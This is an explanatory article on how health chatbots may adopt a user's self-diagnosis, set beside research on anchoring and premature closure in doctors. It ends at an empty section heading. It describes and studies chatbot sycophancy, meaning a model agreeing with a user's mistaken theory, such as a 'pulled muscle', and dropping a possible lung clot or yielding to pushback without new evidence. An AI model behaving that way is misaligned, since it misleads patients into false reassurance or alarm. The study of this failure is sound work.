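# Health chatbots and the risk of adopting a patient's self-diagnosis

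## What does it mean for a health chatbot to adopt a self-diagnosis?

A health chatbot is a conversational program, built on a large language model, that people use for health questions. It can be made specially for health or be a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. Many users come with a self-diagnosis, which is a specific condition they believe they have before any professional or chatbot has assessed them. The chatbot can test that belief against the symptoms, or it can adopt the belief by assuming it is correct and basing its answer on it. Doctors face the same choice when a patient suggests a diagnosis, and most of the terms for describing what goes wrong come from research on diagnostic error in medicine.

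In a hypothetical case, a 45-year-old tells a chatbot that they came home on a long flight two days ago and now have a sharp chest pain when they breathe in. They add, "I think I've pulled a muscle."

It's a sensible guess, because people strain muscles lifting suitcases into overhead lockers, and a strained muscle between the ribs hurts on every deep breath. A pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs, usually from a deep vein in the leg, causes the same pain. Pain on breathing in and breathlessness are its most common symptoms, according to Creager, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in the American *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism*. Long flights make clots more likely, because hours of cramped sitting slow the blood in the legs. Reyes and Abe, in *Deep Vein Thrombosis and Pulmonary Embolism*, a chapter of the US Centers for Disease Control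 and Prevention's 2026 travel-health handbook, put the risk at two to four times the usual, though the data are inconsistent, with most of the clots appearing in the first week or two after the flight. The absolute risk is still small. They cite estimates of one clot per 4,656 passenger journeys and one per 6,000 for flights of more than four hours.

Those odds apply to anyone getting off the plane, and a new chest pain raises them. Even so, the traveller probably doesn't have a clot. Creager and colleagues report that fewer than one in ten of the patients doctors evaluate for embolism have one. But an embolism that isn't recognised early and treated kills between 8% and 30% of patients, according to *Previously undiagnosed scoliosis presenting as pleuritic chest pain in the emergency department*, so anyone answering the traveller has to consider it.

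### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. The patient notices a problem and is probably the first person to interpret it. A clinician then gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis, and repeats these steps as more information comes in. The working diagnosis usually starts as a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The condition at the top is the leading diagnosis. For the traveller, the list might be muscle strain, a chest infection, a clot, a partly collapsed lung, and inflammation around the heart.

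The next step is to ask questions whose answers help distinguish between the candidate diagnoses. Asking again whether it hurts to breathe in doesn't help, because every candidate can cause that. Asking about a swollen leg is much more useful, because a leg clot causes swelling and a strained chest muscle doesn't. The likelihood ratio measures how many times as often a finding occurs in people with a disease as in people without it. In a hypothetical example, if 40% of people with an embolism had a swollen leg, compared with 10% of people without one, the ratio would be 4, and a swollen leg would count noticeably in favour of a clot. A ratio of 1 means the finding is no help.

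One of doctors' standard question sets for embolism, the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria, has eight items. A chatbot could ask about six of them: age under 50, no coughing up of blood, no oestrogen use, no earlier clot, no swelling in one leg, and no surgery or injury in the past four weeks that needed a hospital stay. The other two, pulse and blood oxygen, need measuring. If a doctor already puts the chance of embolism below 15% and the patient meets all eight criteria, the doctor stops testing for it. Otherwise, doctors usually order a D-dimer blood test, which can exclude a clot in patients at low or intermediate risk, and then a CT scan of the lung arteries if the blood test can't rule out a clot.

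A chatbot can order neither, but it can triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care. If it tells someone who needs a doctor today to wait a week, it has under-triaged them, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the case requires.

The diagnosis is still a hypothesis, and before acting on it clinicians should check that it explains all the findings and fits the patient's circumstances. A pulled muscle would explain the traveller's pain, but it has no connection to the flight, which may be a coincidence or the most important detail the traveller mentioned.

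A patient's theory can affect the result even when a clinician uses a scoring rule. The Wells score, another standard tool for embolism, gives 3 points if the clinician thinks embolism is more likely than the alternatives. Suppose the traveller's pulse is 105, which scores 1.5 points, and no other item applies (the flight scores nothing because the immobility item requires at least three days). Embolism then counts as unlikely. If the clinician suspects a clot above all else, the score rises to 4.5, above the cut-off of 4, and embolism counts as likely. The YEARS rule, which sets the threshold for the D-dimer blood test, also depends on the clinician's judgement. With a D-dimer of 700 micrograms per litre, the traveller gets a scan if the clinician considers embolism the most likely diagnosis. If the clinician has settled on muscle strain, and the traveller is not coughing up blood and has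 no sign of a leg clot, the threshold rises from 500 to 1,000 and the traveller goes home without a scan. The clinician may have good grounds for putting strain first, but the patient's suggestion is not enough on its own.

### How an early theory distorts the process

Anchoring means giving too much weight to early information and adjusting too little when later evidence points elsewhere. Suppose the traveller mentions, a few messages in, that one calf has been sore since the flight. A clot should now seem much more likely, but someone who has anchored on "pulled a muscle" will consider it only slightly more likely than before.

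Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or weigh evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis one already holds. A chatbot that has accepted the patient's explanation of a pulled muscle could show this bias in its questions. It might ask "Did you lift anything heavy?" and "Does it hurt when you press on it?" and get a yes to both, but never ask whether the leg is swollen. The yes to the second question is weaker evidence than it seems, because chest wall tenderness is not unusual in pulmonary embolism either. The chatbot might also interpret the sore calf as a second pulled muscle.

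Anchoring and confirmation bias are easy to confuse because both look like sticking to a first idea. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, distinguish them by timing. Anchoring affects how information is first weighted, and even an irrelevant anchor, such as an arbitrary number, can cause it. Confirmation bias comes later and affects the search that a meaningful hypothesis prompts. A patient's suggested diagnosis is both early and meaningful, so it can trigger either bias.

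Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before checking the reasonable alternatives. In the example, it happens in the first reply, which recommends painkillers and rest without asking any questions. Usage of the term varies. UCSF's *Primer 3*, a 2025 teaching text on clinical reasoning, lists anchoring and premature closure as a single entry in its table of biases but defines them separately in the text. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) regard premature closure as a result of a doctor putting too much confidence in an early, biased hypothesis, rather than as a bias itself.

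The errors also reinforce one another. As *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* describes, moving away from an anchor requires looking for data for and against the first idea, but premature closure ends that search early and confirmation bias skews it.

These terms describe human thinking. For a chatbot, they can describe only the pattern in its answers, such as which questions it asks and which conditions it leaves out. The fourth term, sycophancy, comes from research on language models and means a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions that must all be met: the user gives a cue, such as a belief; the answer shifts towards it; and the shift makes the answer's reasoning worse, for instance by dropping a relevant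 alternative or leaving a shaky premise unexamined. "I think I've pulled a muscle" is a cue. Opening a reply with "that sounds painful" does not shift it towards the muscle theory, so sympathy alone doesn't count. A reply that accepts the theory and omits the possibility of a clot meets all three conditions.

Sycophancy can also appear later in the conversation. Suppose the chatbot raises the possibility of a clot, and the traveller answers, "No, I'm sure it's just muscular." This is pushback, an objection that adds no clinical information, so it gives the chatbot no reason to stop considering a clot. If the traveller had instead written that a hospital scan that morning showed clear lung arteries, the chatbot would be right to drop the possibility, and Li and colleagues count that as proper updating.

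### How the theory gets into the answer

A language model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, computing each from all the text before it. That text includes any instructions from the company running the chatbot, everything the user has written, and the chatbot's own earlier replies. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes an answer as depending on both the knowledge stored in the model during training and the information in the conversation.

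So the flight, the pain and the muscle theory reach the model in one stretch of text. Only the wording ("I think") marks the theory as an opinion. There is no simple way to make the model ignore the theory, and doing so wouldn't obviously be good, since the model uses the same general process to take the flight into account. If the chatbot writes "muscle strain" in a bad first reply, those words also become part of the input for everything it writes next.

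### Four things a chatbot can do with a self-diagnosis

A chatbot can treat the self-diagnosis as evidence. The traveller may have felt something give while lifting a bag, or may recognise the feeling from an earlier strain of the same muscle. The chatbot should therefore ask why the traveller suspects a strain, treat that as more likely only as far as the answer justifies, and keep considering a clot until something has ruled it out. It should also say plainly that the traveller needs an examination today to tell the two apart. A patient's theory almost always deserves some weight, though it is hard to judge how much.

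Belief adoption means that a health chatbot makes the user's self-diagnosis its own leading diagnosis. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) measure this in *The Patient Is Always Right?*. They give a model a vignette (a written patient case) and have it rank five candidate diagnoses. A simulated patient then says which condition they believe they have, without adding any symptoms, and the researchers check whether that condition has moved to the top of the ranking.

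The final list alone can mislead, because the chatbot might have ranked muscle strain first from the symptoms anyway, in which case it merely agrees with the traveller. Deleting the sentence about the muscle and keeping everything else shows whether the leading diagnosis changes. The rest of the list also matters, since a chatbot can reasonably rank strain first and still send the traveller to a doctor because of the diagnosis in third place.

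In real conversations, which seldom contain a ranked list, a chatbot can adopt a self-diagnosis without stating it. If the traveller asks, "Should I use heat or ice?" and the chatbot recommends ice, its whole answer assumes that the traveller has a pulled muscle, even though it never says so. Li and colleagues call this premise endorsement.

If the traveller really has pulled a muscle, the advice about ice was fine, but the chatbot still arrived at it the wrong way. Shapira and colleagues judge whether the support available at the time warranted a change of answer, whatever the truth later turns out to be. That seems the right standard here, because the chatbot had no information that ruled out a clot and would have given the same reply to a traveller who had one.

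The chatbot can ignore the self-diagnosis and give a stock list of causes of chest pain. This seemingly safe answer discards whatever the traveller knew and leaves the self-diagnosis unchallenged. Someone who believes they have pulled a muscle can easily pick "muscle strain" from the list and go to bed if the chatbot doesn't explain why this pain might be something else.

A chatbot can also wrongly reject a self-diagnosis. Suppose the traveller in the example instead writes "I think I have a clot in my lung" and is correct. A chatbot that reassures the traveller that it's only sore muscles from carrying luggage has dismissed a correct diagnosis. Making chatbots harder to sway, in order to reduce adoption, could produce more of these errors, so a low adoption rate alone is weak evidence that a chatbot handles self-diagnoses well.

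### Harm in both directions

In the original example, adopting the self-diagnosis leads to false reassurance. The traveller has a clot, but the chatbot accepts that the problem is muscular, and a person who might have gone to hospital stays at home.

If the sentence is changed, adopting the self-diagnosis can lead to a false alarm. The traveller writes that it must be a clot, the chatbot agrees, and the cause is a strained muscle. Sending this traveller to be examined is still correct because the symptoms are the same, but the chatbot is wrong to present the clot as established. The traveller will have a frightening night at the least, and someone who trusts the answer may look for blood-thinning drugs at home, which can cause bleeding. The patient may also have unnecessary tests later. The National Academies warn that a false-positive or slightly abnormal result can set off more tests and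 unnecessary treatment.

A chatbot that adopts a mistaken self-diagnosis can raise a false alarm about one disease while overlooking another. It would do both if it agreed that the traveller had a clot when the actual illness was pneumonia.

Which of the two harms is worse, and by how much, depends on the condition. For embolism, the benefit of prompt treatment can greatly exceed the harm of treating someone needlessly, so doctors test on fairly slight suspicion. When the treatment is dangerous and the disease progresses slowly, they wait for more evidence. A chatbot that leans towards whatever diagnosis the user proposed will be too cautious with some people and too relaxed with others, depending on which illness they fear.

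## How does an early suggested diagnosis lead doctors astray?

Doctors often receive a suggested diagnosis before they examine the patient, such as in a family doctor's referral letter or a triage nurse's note in the record. Many of these suggestions are right, and a doctor who ignored them all would be slower and probably worse at diagnosis. But they can lead doctors astray when doctors stop checking whether they are correct.

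### What reviews of past errors found

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) collected 100 cases in which hospital internists got a diagnosis wrong. They found the cases through quality checks, voluntary reports and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, then reviewed the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. Ninety cases involved injury, including 33 deaths.

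Errors in the doctors' thinking contributed to 74% of the cases, and problems in the organisation, such as poor communication, to 65%. Nearly half the cases had both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and a lack of medical knowledge was uncommon.

However, the collection contains only errors. It leaves out cases where a doctor settled on the first plausible diagnosis and was right, which presumably happens often. The review therefore can't show how much stopping early raises the risk of a mistake. To measure that, researchers have to compare similar patients whose doctors did and didn't start with a suggested diagnosis.

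### Heart failure in the triage note

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 emergency department visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018 by patients who had heart failure and were short of breath. Before a doctor saw each patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. The researchers compared the 4.1% of visits in which the nurse's note mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure), with the visits in which it didn't.

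Worsening heart failure and pulmonary embolism both make people breathless. Doctors tested for embolism about a third less often when the note mentioned heart failure (8.8% of visits against 13.4%). When they did test for it in those visits, they started 15.5 minutes later on average. They were also more likely to order a blood test that checks for worsening heart failure (78.0% against 71.1%). These figures allow for differences in the patients' recorded health and compare visits to the same doctor, so they don't just reflect some doctors ordering more tests than others.

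Less testing would be reasonable if patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had fewer clots. To check, Ly and colleagues counted every embolism diagnosed within 30 days, assuming that a missed clot keeps causing breathlessness until somebody finds it. The rates didn't differ significantly, at 1.2% when the note mentioned heart failure and 1.1% when it didn't. But doctors found an embolism during the emergency visit in 0.08% of the first group, compared with 0.23% of the second. Clots seem to have been just as common when the note mentioned heart failure, but doctors found them later.

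The evidence that doctors tested less is much stronger than the evidence that they diagnosed embolisms late. Before adjustment, doctors found an embolism during 0.05% of the visits with heart failure in the note, or about two of roughly 4,400 patients. There would have been ten or eleven at the rate found in the other visits. The study has no data on whether the delay harmed anyone.

The nurses had reasons for writing "heart failure." They may have noticed swelling in both legs or known the patient from earlier flare-ups, and the researchers couldn't see such details in the data. The patient may also have blamed their heart failure when talking to the nurse, then said the same to the doctor. Ly and colleagues can't rule this out. If it happened, the doctors were responding to the patient's own theory, and the note only reflected it.

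### Experiments that plant a diagnosis

An experiment avoids these problems because the researchers decide at random who hears the suggestion. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) used a patient simulator, a mannequin with a pulse, voiced remotely by an experienced doctor. The simulated patient was having a heart attack. When asked why he had come, he said he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness, and the doctor had sent him in urgently. Some participants heard only that it was an emergency. Others heard that the family doctor thought it was a heart attack, or thought it was a pulmonary embolism. The rest of the script was the same for everyone.

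The participants were 156 fourth-year medical students. With no suggestion, 92% recognised the heart attack, and with the correct suggestion 94% did. With the wrong suggestion, only 27% did, and 60% diagnosed an embolism. Meyer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 44 hospital doctors, leaving out the correct suggestion. The doctors did better, but the wrong suggestion still reduced correct diagnoses from 95% to 65%.

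Participants counted as correct if they mentioned a heart attack even as a possibility, so those who failed had not named it at all. However, the researchers stopped the doctors' part at a planned interim check, with 44 of about 80 participants, because the difference was already large enough. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to overstate the effect.

The wrong suggestion also changed what the doctors did. Those who had heard "embolism" ordered D-dimer tests more often than those who had heard no diagnosis (52% against 17%) and examined the patient's legs more often (35% against 5%). They gave nitroglycerin, a drug for heart pain, less often (21% against 76%). These are sensible choices for an embolism, but participants did little to find out whether the patient had one. The students typically asked one question about its symptoms or risk factors, and the doctors asked three. Students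 who heard the wrong diagnosis had five minutes instead of four so that they could check it, but they asked no more questions overall than students who heard none.

Most of the doctors would probably have caught the mistake soon afterwards. Of those who heard the wrong suggestion, 91% either recognised the heart attack or ordered a full electrocardiogram, the heart tracing that would most likely have revealed it. Only 54% of the students did either.

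Experiments with written cases show smaller effects. Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012), in *Accepting Diagnostic Suggestions by Residents*, gave 24 residents (doctors training in a specialty) six cases with a suggested diagnosis to accept or reject, three correct and three wrong. On average, the residents accepted 2.21 of the three correct diagnoses but rejected only 1.42 of the three wrong ones, so they accepted slightly more than half of the wrong ones. They had as much experience with the wrongly suggested diseases as with the others. But nobody in the comparison diagnosed the cases without a suggestion, so the cases with wrong suggestions may just have been harder.

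Most diagnostic suggestions that doctors meet at work are correct. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up experiment by the same group, tested whether a run of correct suggestions makes doctors less critical of the next one. The researchers gave 38 residents eight cases each, with 75 seconds per case. Half the residents saw four correct suggestions followed by four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. The order made no significant difference. Four cases may be too few to build up trust, and the residents rejected a fifth of the correct suggestions, so many of them can't have noticed an unbroken run.

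In both orders, the residents found it harder to reject a wrong suggestion than to accept a correct one. Van den Berge and colleagues state that the residents accepted 52% of the wrong suggestions, but the average scores they report work out at about 41%. Even the lower figure is high for these cases. In a pilot, 15 similar participants who saw no suggestion diagnosed 82% of the cases correctly. Even at the lower figure, the residents rejected only 59% of the wrong suggestions, although rejecting a diagnosis ought to be easier than naming the right one.

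### Why the experiments disagree

One experiment found no loss of accuracy from a wrong suggested diagnosis. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (2022), Staal, Speelman and colleagues wrote six referral letters and sent them to Dutch medical interns, who were about 24 years old and had spent just under two years in clinical training. Each intern read two letters without a suggested diagnosis, two with a correct one and two with a wrong one. Forty-four interns finished, and the main analysis covers 39 of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average accuracy was 0.46 without a suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one, differences that could easily be due to chance. The interns' confidence and the time they took didn't change significantly either.

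The suggestions shortened the interns' lists of alternative diagnoses, from an average of 1.85 when the letter contained no diagnosis to 1.52 when it contained the correct one and 1.42 when it contained a wrong one. It isn't clear that this did any harm. Interns who got a case right had listed about as many alternatives as those who got it wrong, and Staal and colleagues say a shorter list may simply be more efficient. They also collected the alternatives only after the interns had given all six diagnoses, so the lists may not match what the interns were considering when they decided.

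The effect of a suggestion varied widely between letters. For a patient with a twisted ovary, the correct suggestion raised the share of interns who got the diagnosis right from 17% with no suggestion to 50%. For a patient with a skin infection of the leg, interns did best when the letter wrongly suggested a deep vein clot (73% correct, against 31% with no suggestion). There is no obvious reason why a wrong suggestion should help so much. Only 11 to 16 interns read each version of a letter, so some of these differences are probably noise.

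Staal and colleagues suspect that inexperience protected their interns, because beginners work through a case step by step while experienced doctors rely on recognising a pattern. This is hard to believe, because in Meyer and colleagues' simulator study the students were misled far more often than the doctors.

A better explanation is that the tasks were different. In the simulator, participants learned a fact only if they asked for it. Those who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to recognise the heart attack, and someone who was already thinking about the lungs had less reason to ask. The interns had a complete letter, so they couldn't miss a finding by failing to ask about it. The residents in van den Berge and colleagues' experiments also had all the facts on the page. But in the follow-up they had just over a minute and needed only to agree or disagree,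 which makes it easy to accept a suggestion. The interns took two minutes or more per letter and had to write their own diagnosis.

The letters were also difficult: interns got about half of them wrong with no suggestion, and those errors add noise to the comparison. With 39 people and two letters per condition, the study could have missed a fall in accuracy of ten percentage points, but not one as large as the fall among Meyer and colleagues' students.

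The experiments conflict less than they first seem to. A suggested diagnosis went with fewer tests in the emergency departments, little probing in the simulator and fewer alternatives in the letters. All three are narrower searches, and a narrower search produces a wrong diagnosis only if it misses something that mattered. The simulator is the closest of these set-ups to a conversation with a chatbot, because a person who believes they have pulled a muscle may well not mention a sore calf unless the chatbot asks.

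### Confidence in the first idea

Doctors also form early theories of their own, usually within seconds. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) studied how doctors who already have a first idea respond to a list of other possibilities. Earlier studies, some by the same group, had found that such lists make doctors more accurate, and the researchers wanted to find out why. UK family doctors read a short description of a patient, gave a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. In some cases they then saw a list of 12 to 23 possible diagnoses. Afterwards they received more information and could change their minds.

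The lists had no consistent effect. In the first experiment, 194 doctors changed their diagnosis in 50% of the cases with a list and 47% of those without. In the second, 248 doctors did so in 15% of the cases with a list and 19% of those without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The doctors' initial certainty mattered much more. In the second experiment, they could request up to seven more facts about the patient, which the researchers had designed to be neutral. For each extra point of certainty, doctors requested about 8% fewer facts, and their odds of changing the diagnosis were about a third lower. Doctors who were more certain also thought the neutral facts supported their diagnosis more strongly.

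This fits Al Essa and colleagues' view that premature closure comes from too much confidence in an early hypothesis, but it doesn't prove it. Kourtidis and colleagues measured certainty without changing it, and a doctor may be certain for good reasons. Sticking with the first diagnosis was also often sensible, since the extra facts were meant to be uninformative.

Harmless diagnoses were especially hard to shift. One version of a chest pain scenario suggested a muscular cause, and the other suggested angina, which is pain from a poor blood supply to the heart. Both versions included the same extra facts. Without a list, doctors who had diagnosed muscular pain rated the support from these facts at 6.32 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.94 for those who had diagnosed angina. Across the second experiment, doctors became 1.24 points more certain of harmless diagnoses and 0.41 points less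 certain of serious ones as the neutral facts came in. Part of this may be good reasoning, since one of the "neutral" facts was a normal heart tracing, which fits a sore muscle somewhat better than heart disease.

The third experiment tested whether doctors had used the list to confirm what they already thought. Kourtidis and colleagues removed the most likely diagnosis from the list and showed the altered list to a new group of doctors. Among doctors whose first idea had been that diagnosis, 18.9% changed their minds when the list omitted it, 18.0% when they saw no list, and 9.4% when the list included it. Seeing their own diagnosis on the list may have reassured them.

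### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge?

Researchers disagree about why an early suggested diagnosis misleads doctors. Many blame doctors' reasoning, arguing that doctors know enough to get the case right but that quick, intuitive judgement favours whatever comes to mind first. In a review of 100 errors that supports this view, Graber, Franklin and Gordon attributed only about 3% to gaps in knowledge.

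Critics reply that a reviewer reading the file can't tell a bias from a gap in knowledge. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias in Diagnostic Reasoning*, illustrate this with an error from that review. A doctor diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a patient with a high white-cell count. The count had been stable, and the patient had a bone marrow disorder. The review classed this as giving too much weight to one finding. But a doctor who had heard of the disorder and didn't know it could look like this would make the same mistake.

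Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) found direct evidence that people are bad at identifying biases in this way. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, they asked 37 doctors to read eight cases and pick out the biases in each from a list. They recruited the doctors from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so the participants had a special interest in the subject. The doctors' agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The doctors also reported about twice as many biases when the ending implied that the diagnosis was wrong (3.45 per case) as when it implied that the diagnosis was right (1.75).

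There is reason to doubt Graber, Franklin and Gordon's ranking of premature closure as the leading cause, because they judged what the doctors were thinking while knowing that every case was an error. The experiments with planted diagnoses avoid this problem because they only count wrong answers.

The best evidence that knowledge matters comes from experiments led by Sílvia Mamede in the Netherlands. In *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024) asked 68 residents which findings distinguish each of six diseases from others that look like it. A week later the residents diagnosed a case of each. In half the cases, a striking finding early in the description suggested a different disease. The researchers wanted to see whether the residents would anchor on it.

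Residents with more and less of this knowledge did equally well when the misleading finding was absent. When it was present, the more knowledgeable residents were less likely to give the wrong diagnosis it suggested. Both groups spent longer on these cases and felt less sure of their answers, apparently because they sensed that something didn't fit. The more knowledgeable residents spent no more time on them than the others, so extra time alone can't explain their advantage.

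The 2020 experiment had a similar result for availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, for instance because the doctor has just seen a case of it. The 62 residents first read cases of certain diseases and then diagnosed patients who had similar symptoms but different illnesses. The less knowledgeable half wrongly gave a diagnosis they had just seen to an average of 0.97 out of four such patients, compared with 0.35 for the more knowledgeable half. Across all the residents, however, having just seen a disease didn't significantly increase these errors.

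Both experiments measured how much the residents already knew, but residents who know more may differ in other ways. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, a randomised experiment with 91 residents in Brazil, instead changed what residents knew by having them practise telling similar diseases apart. When Mamede, De Carvalho-Filho and their colleagues tried to bias the residents a week later, accuracy fell only among those who had not practised on the relevant diseases.

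This account fits Meyer and colleagues' students less well. Before the simulation, the students had listed the typical symptoms of a heart attack. Those who knew that the type of pain and where it spreads are important were no more likely to ask the patient about them, and the students who were misled had scored as well on knowledge as those who weren't. Of the students who heard no suggestion, 92% recognised the heart attack, so ignorance of heart attacks can't explain why only 27% did after hearing "embolism". The questionnaire didn't cover which findings separate a heart attack from an embolism, so the misled students may still have lacked this more specific kind of knowledge, which Mamede's experiments measure.

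The most likely explanation combines the two views. An early suggestion can cause a doctor to misdiagnose a case they would otherwise have got right, and knowing which findings separate the competing diagnoses makes the error easier to correct. It is less certain how well that knowledge protects against a diagnosis proposed by another person. The misleading details in the anchoring experiment were findings about the patient, whereas a diagnosis in a referral letter is a colleague's opinion, and a doctor may defer to it for reasons that have little to do with medical knowledge.

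## What do doctors do when the patient proposes the diagnosis?

A doctor has little professional reason to defer to a patient's theory, since the patient usually has no medical training and no test results. But the patient has lived with the symptoms for days, is sitting in the room, and may be upset if the doctor rejects the idea. So it isn't obvious whether doctors give a patient's diagnosis less weight than one in a referral letter. Few researchers have tested this directly. Many more have studied whether patients can influence their treatment, which is a different question because a doctor can write a prescription without believing the patient has the disease.

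Patients tend to propose a diagnosis cautiously. *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, a 2024 review of research on recorded consultations, describes patients offering their own explanations in Dutch, American, Finnish, Swedish and British data. In one set of American recordings, patients played down what they knew or phrased the idea as a speculative question. In another, patients who raised a serious possibility, such as a heart problem, showed some worry while presenting it as unlikely. Some patients argued against a diagnosis before the doctor had proposed it. A doctor may therefore have only a hint to respond to. An experiment in which the patient states a theory in one plain sentence does not reproduce that situation.

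### An experiment with a serious suggestion

Sánchez Ordóñez, Rubio Moraga and Bermejo Velasco (2025) ran such an experiment with doctors, published in Spanish as *Impacto del sesgo de anclaje en la toma de decisiones diagnósticas médicas* ("The impact of anchoring bias on medical diagnostic decisions"). In their vignettes the patient suggested a serious disease, which influenced the doctors' diagnoses. In a critique of the experiment, Martínez and Martínez (2026) report the effect as a regression coefficient of 1.396 (p = 0.016). If patients' suggestions made no difference, an effect at least this large would occur in about 1.6% of experiments.

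If the coefficient comes from a logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, the patient's suggestion multiplied the odds of the suggested diagnosis by about four. That could mean a rise from 5% of doctors to 18%, or from 50% to 80%, depending on how many would have given the diagnosis anyway. Under the same assumption, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for that multiplier of about 1.3 to 12.6, so the true effect could be small or very large.

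The experiment also tested only suggestions of serious disease. Doctors have good reason to look harder for a serious disease once somebody mentions it, because missing it could badly harm the patient. A patient who suggests a harmless condition, like the air traveller with the supposed pulled muscle, gives the doctor a reason to look less carefully. Kourtidis and colleagues found that doctors' own diagnoses of harmless conditions were especially hard to change, so patients' suggestions of such conditions may be more dangerous than suggestions of serious disease.

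### Anchoring or confirmation bias?

Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues attribute their result to anchoring. Martínez and Martínez accept the effect but dispute the explanation, because Sánchez Ordóñez's team didn't record what the doctors had suspected before learning of the patient's suggestion.

Suppose a doctor reads about the traveller, including the remark "I think it's a clot", and diagnoses a pulmonary embolism. The doctor may have anchored on the remark, or confirmation bias may have led them to read the later findings as support for it. Or the doctor may have already suspected a clot because of the flight, and the remark had no effect. The written diagnosis is the same in all three cases.

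To separate the two biases, Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment that independently varies the content and timing of an early remark. Half the doctors would get a remark with no medical meaning, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and the other half would get the patient's suggested diagnosis. Within each half, some doctors would list their own possible diagnoses before the remark and some after it. This makes four groups, and a fifth would get no remark.

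If the meaningless remark changed the doctors' judgements, that would be pure anchoring, because the remark gives them no hypothesis to confirm. Comparing the two groups that heard the patient's diagnosis would show whether it affects doctors differently when they already have ideas of their own. Without the fifth group, the researchers could tell whether the timing of a remark matters but not whether the remark has any effect.

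The design would supply the missing baseline, but it might not settle the dispute. A number like 47 can pull a numerical estimate up or down, but it isn't tied to any disease, so it's unclear how it could change a doctor's diagnosis from muscle strain to embolism. Doctors would probably have to state a percentage chance of each disease for the effect to appear. Even if it didn't appear, a patient's suggestion might still act as an anchor because, unlike the number, it is relevant to the diagnosis.

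Timing is another problem, since doctors who write down a diagnosis before hearing the patient's suggestion may stick to it because they have committed to it. If the suggestion then had less effect on them, the researchers couldn't easily tell whether the cause was commitment or a difference between the two biases.

Martínez and Martínez also recommend recording how doctors reach their answers, including which tests they order, which questions they ask and how long they take. A doctor who orders tests that could support the patient's theory and neglects those that could rule out the alternatives is probably showing confirmation bias. But the results of many tests can either support a diagnosis or count against it, as with the extra D-dimer tests for embolism in Meyer and colleagues' simulator.

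Response times are also hard to interpret. Martínez and Martínez suggest that a doctor who deliberates for a long time and keeps the same diagnosis may be trying to justify an anchored impression. Al Essa and colleagues timed 58 medical students on 12 written cases to compare two other predictions, that premature closure would make misled students faster and that competition between two diagnoses would make them slower. A slow doctor could therefore be rationalising or undecided between two plausible diagnoses.

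A wrong diagnosis does the patient the same harm whether it results from anchoring or confirmation bias, but the distinction matters for prevention. Listing several diagnoses at the start is supposed to counter anchoring, while deliberately looking for evidence against the favoured diagnosis is supposed to counter confirmation bias. Researchers have named more than a hundred cognitive biases in medicine, according to *Clarifying the muddle*, a 2026 paper that proposes a way of classifying them.

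### A trial in online consultations

In *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis*, Burtch and colleagues (2026) registered a field experiment that comes closer to practice. Doctors receive an online enquiry and then exchange messages with the patient, who is played by a generative AI system. The researchers randomly assign each doctor to one of three versions of the opening message. The patient mentions no diagnosis in the control version, reports one from an AI system in the second, and reports one from a friend of a friend in the third. The patients are otherwise identical.

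Comparing the AI version with the friend version should show whether doctors react to the source of a suggestion as well as the suggestion itself. Burtch and colleagues planned to measure whether the doctor's diagnosis and advice match the true diagnosis and the right plan of care, including whether the patient needs to be seen in person. They also planned to measure response times, signs of hesitation, and the content of what the doctors write. Because the doctors must ask for information, the trial could detect the narrow questioning that Meyer and colleagues saw in their simulator.

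The trial began in November 2025 and was due to end on 22 February 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. The plan allowed for 288 to 960 doctors. By a standard power calculation, the trial could reliably detect a difference between two groups of about 20 percentage points in correct diagnoses with 288 doctors, or about 11 points with 960. The researchers registered the trial in January 2026, more than six weeks after it began, so the registration offers weaker protection than usual against changes to the plan once data come in.

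The public registration doesn't state whether the suggested diagnoses are right or wrong. If they are all wrong, the trial can show how often doctors adopt a mistaken self-diagnosis but not how often they dismiss a correct one.

### Pressure for treatment

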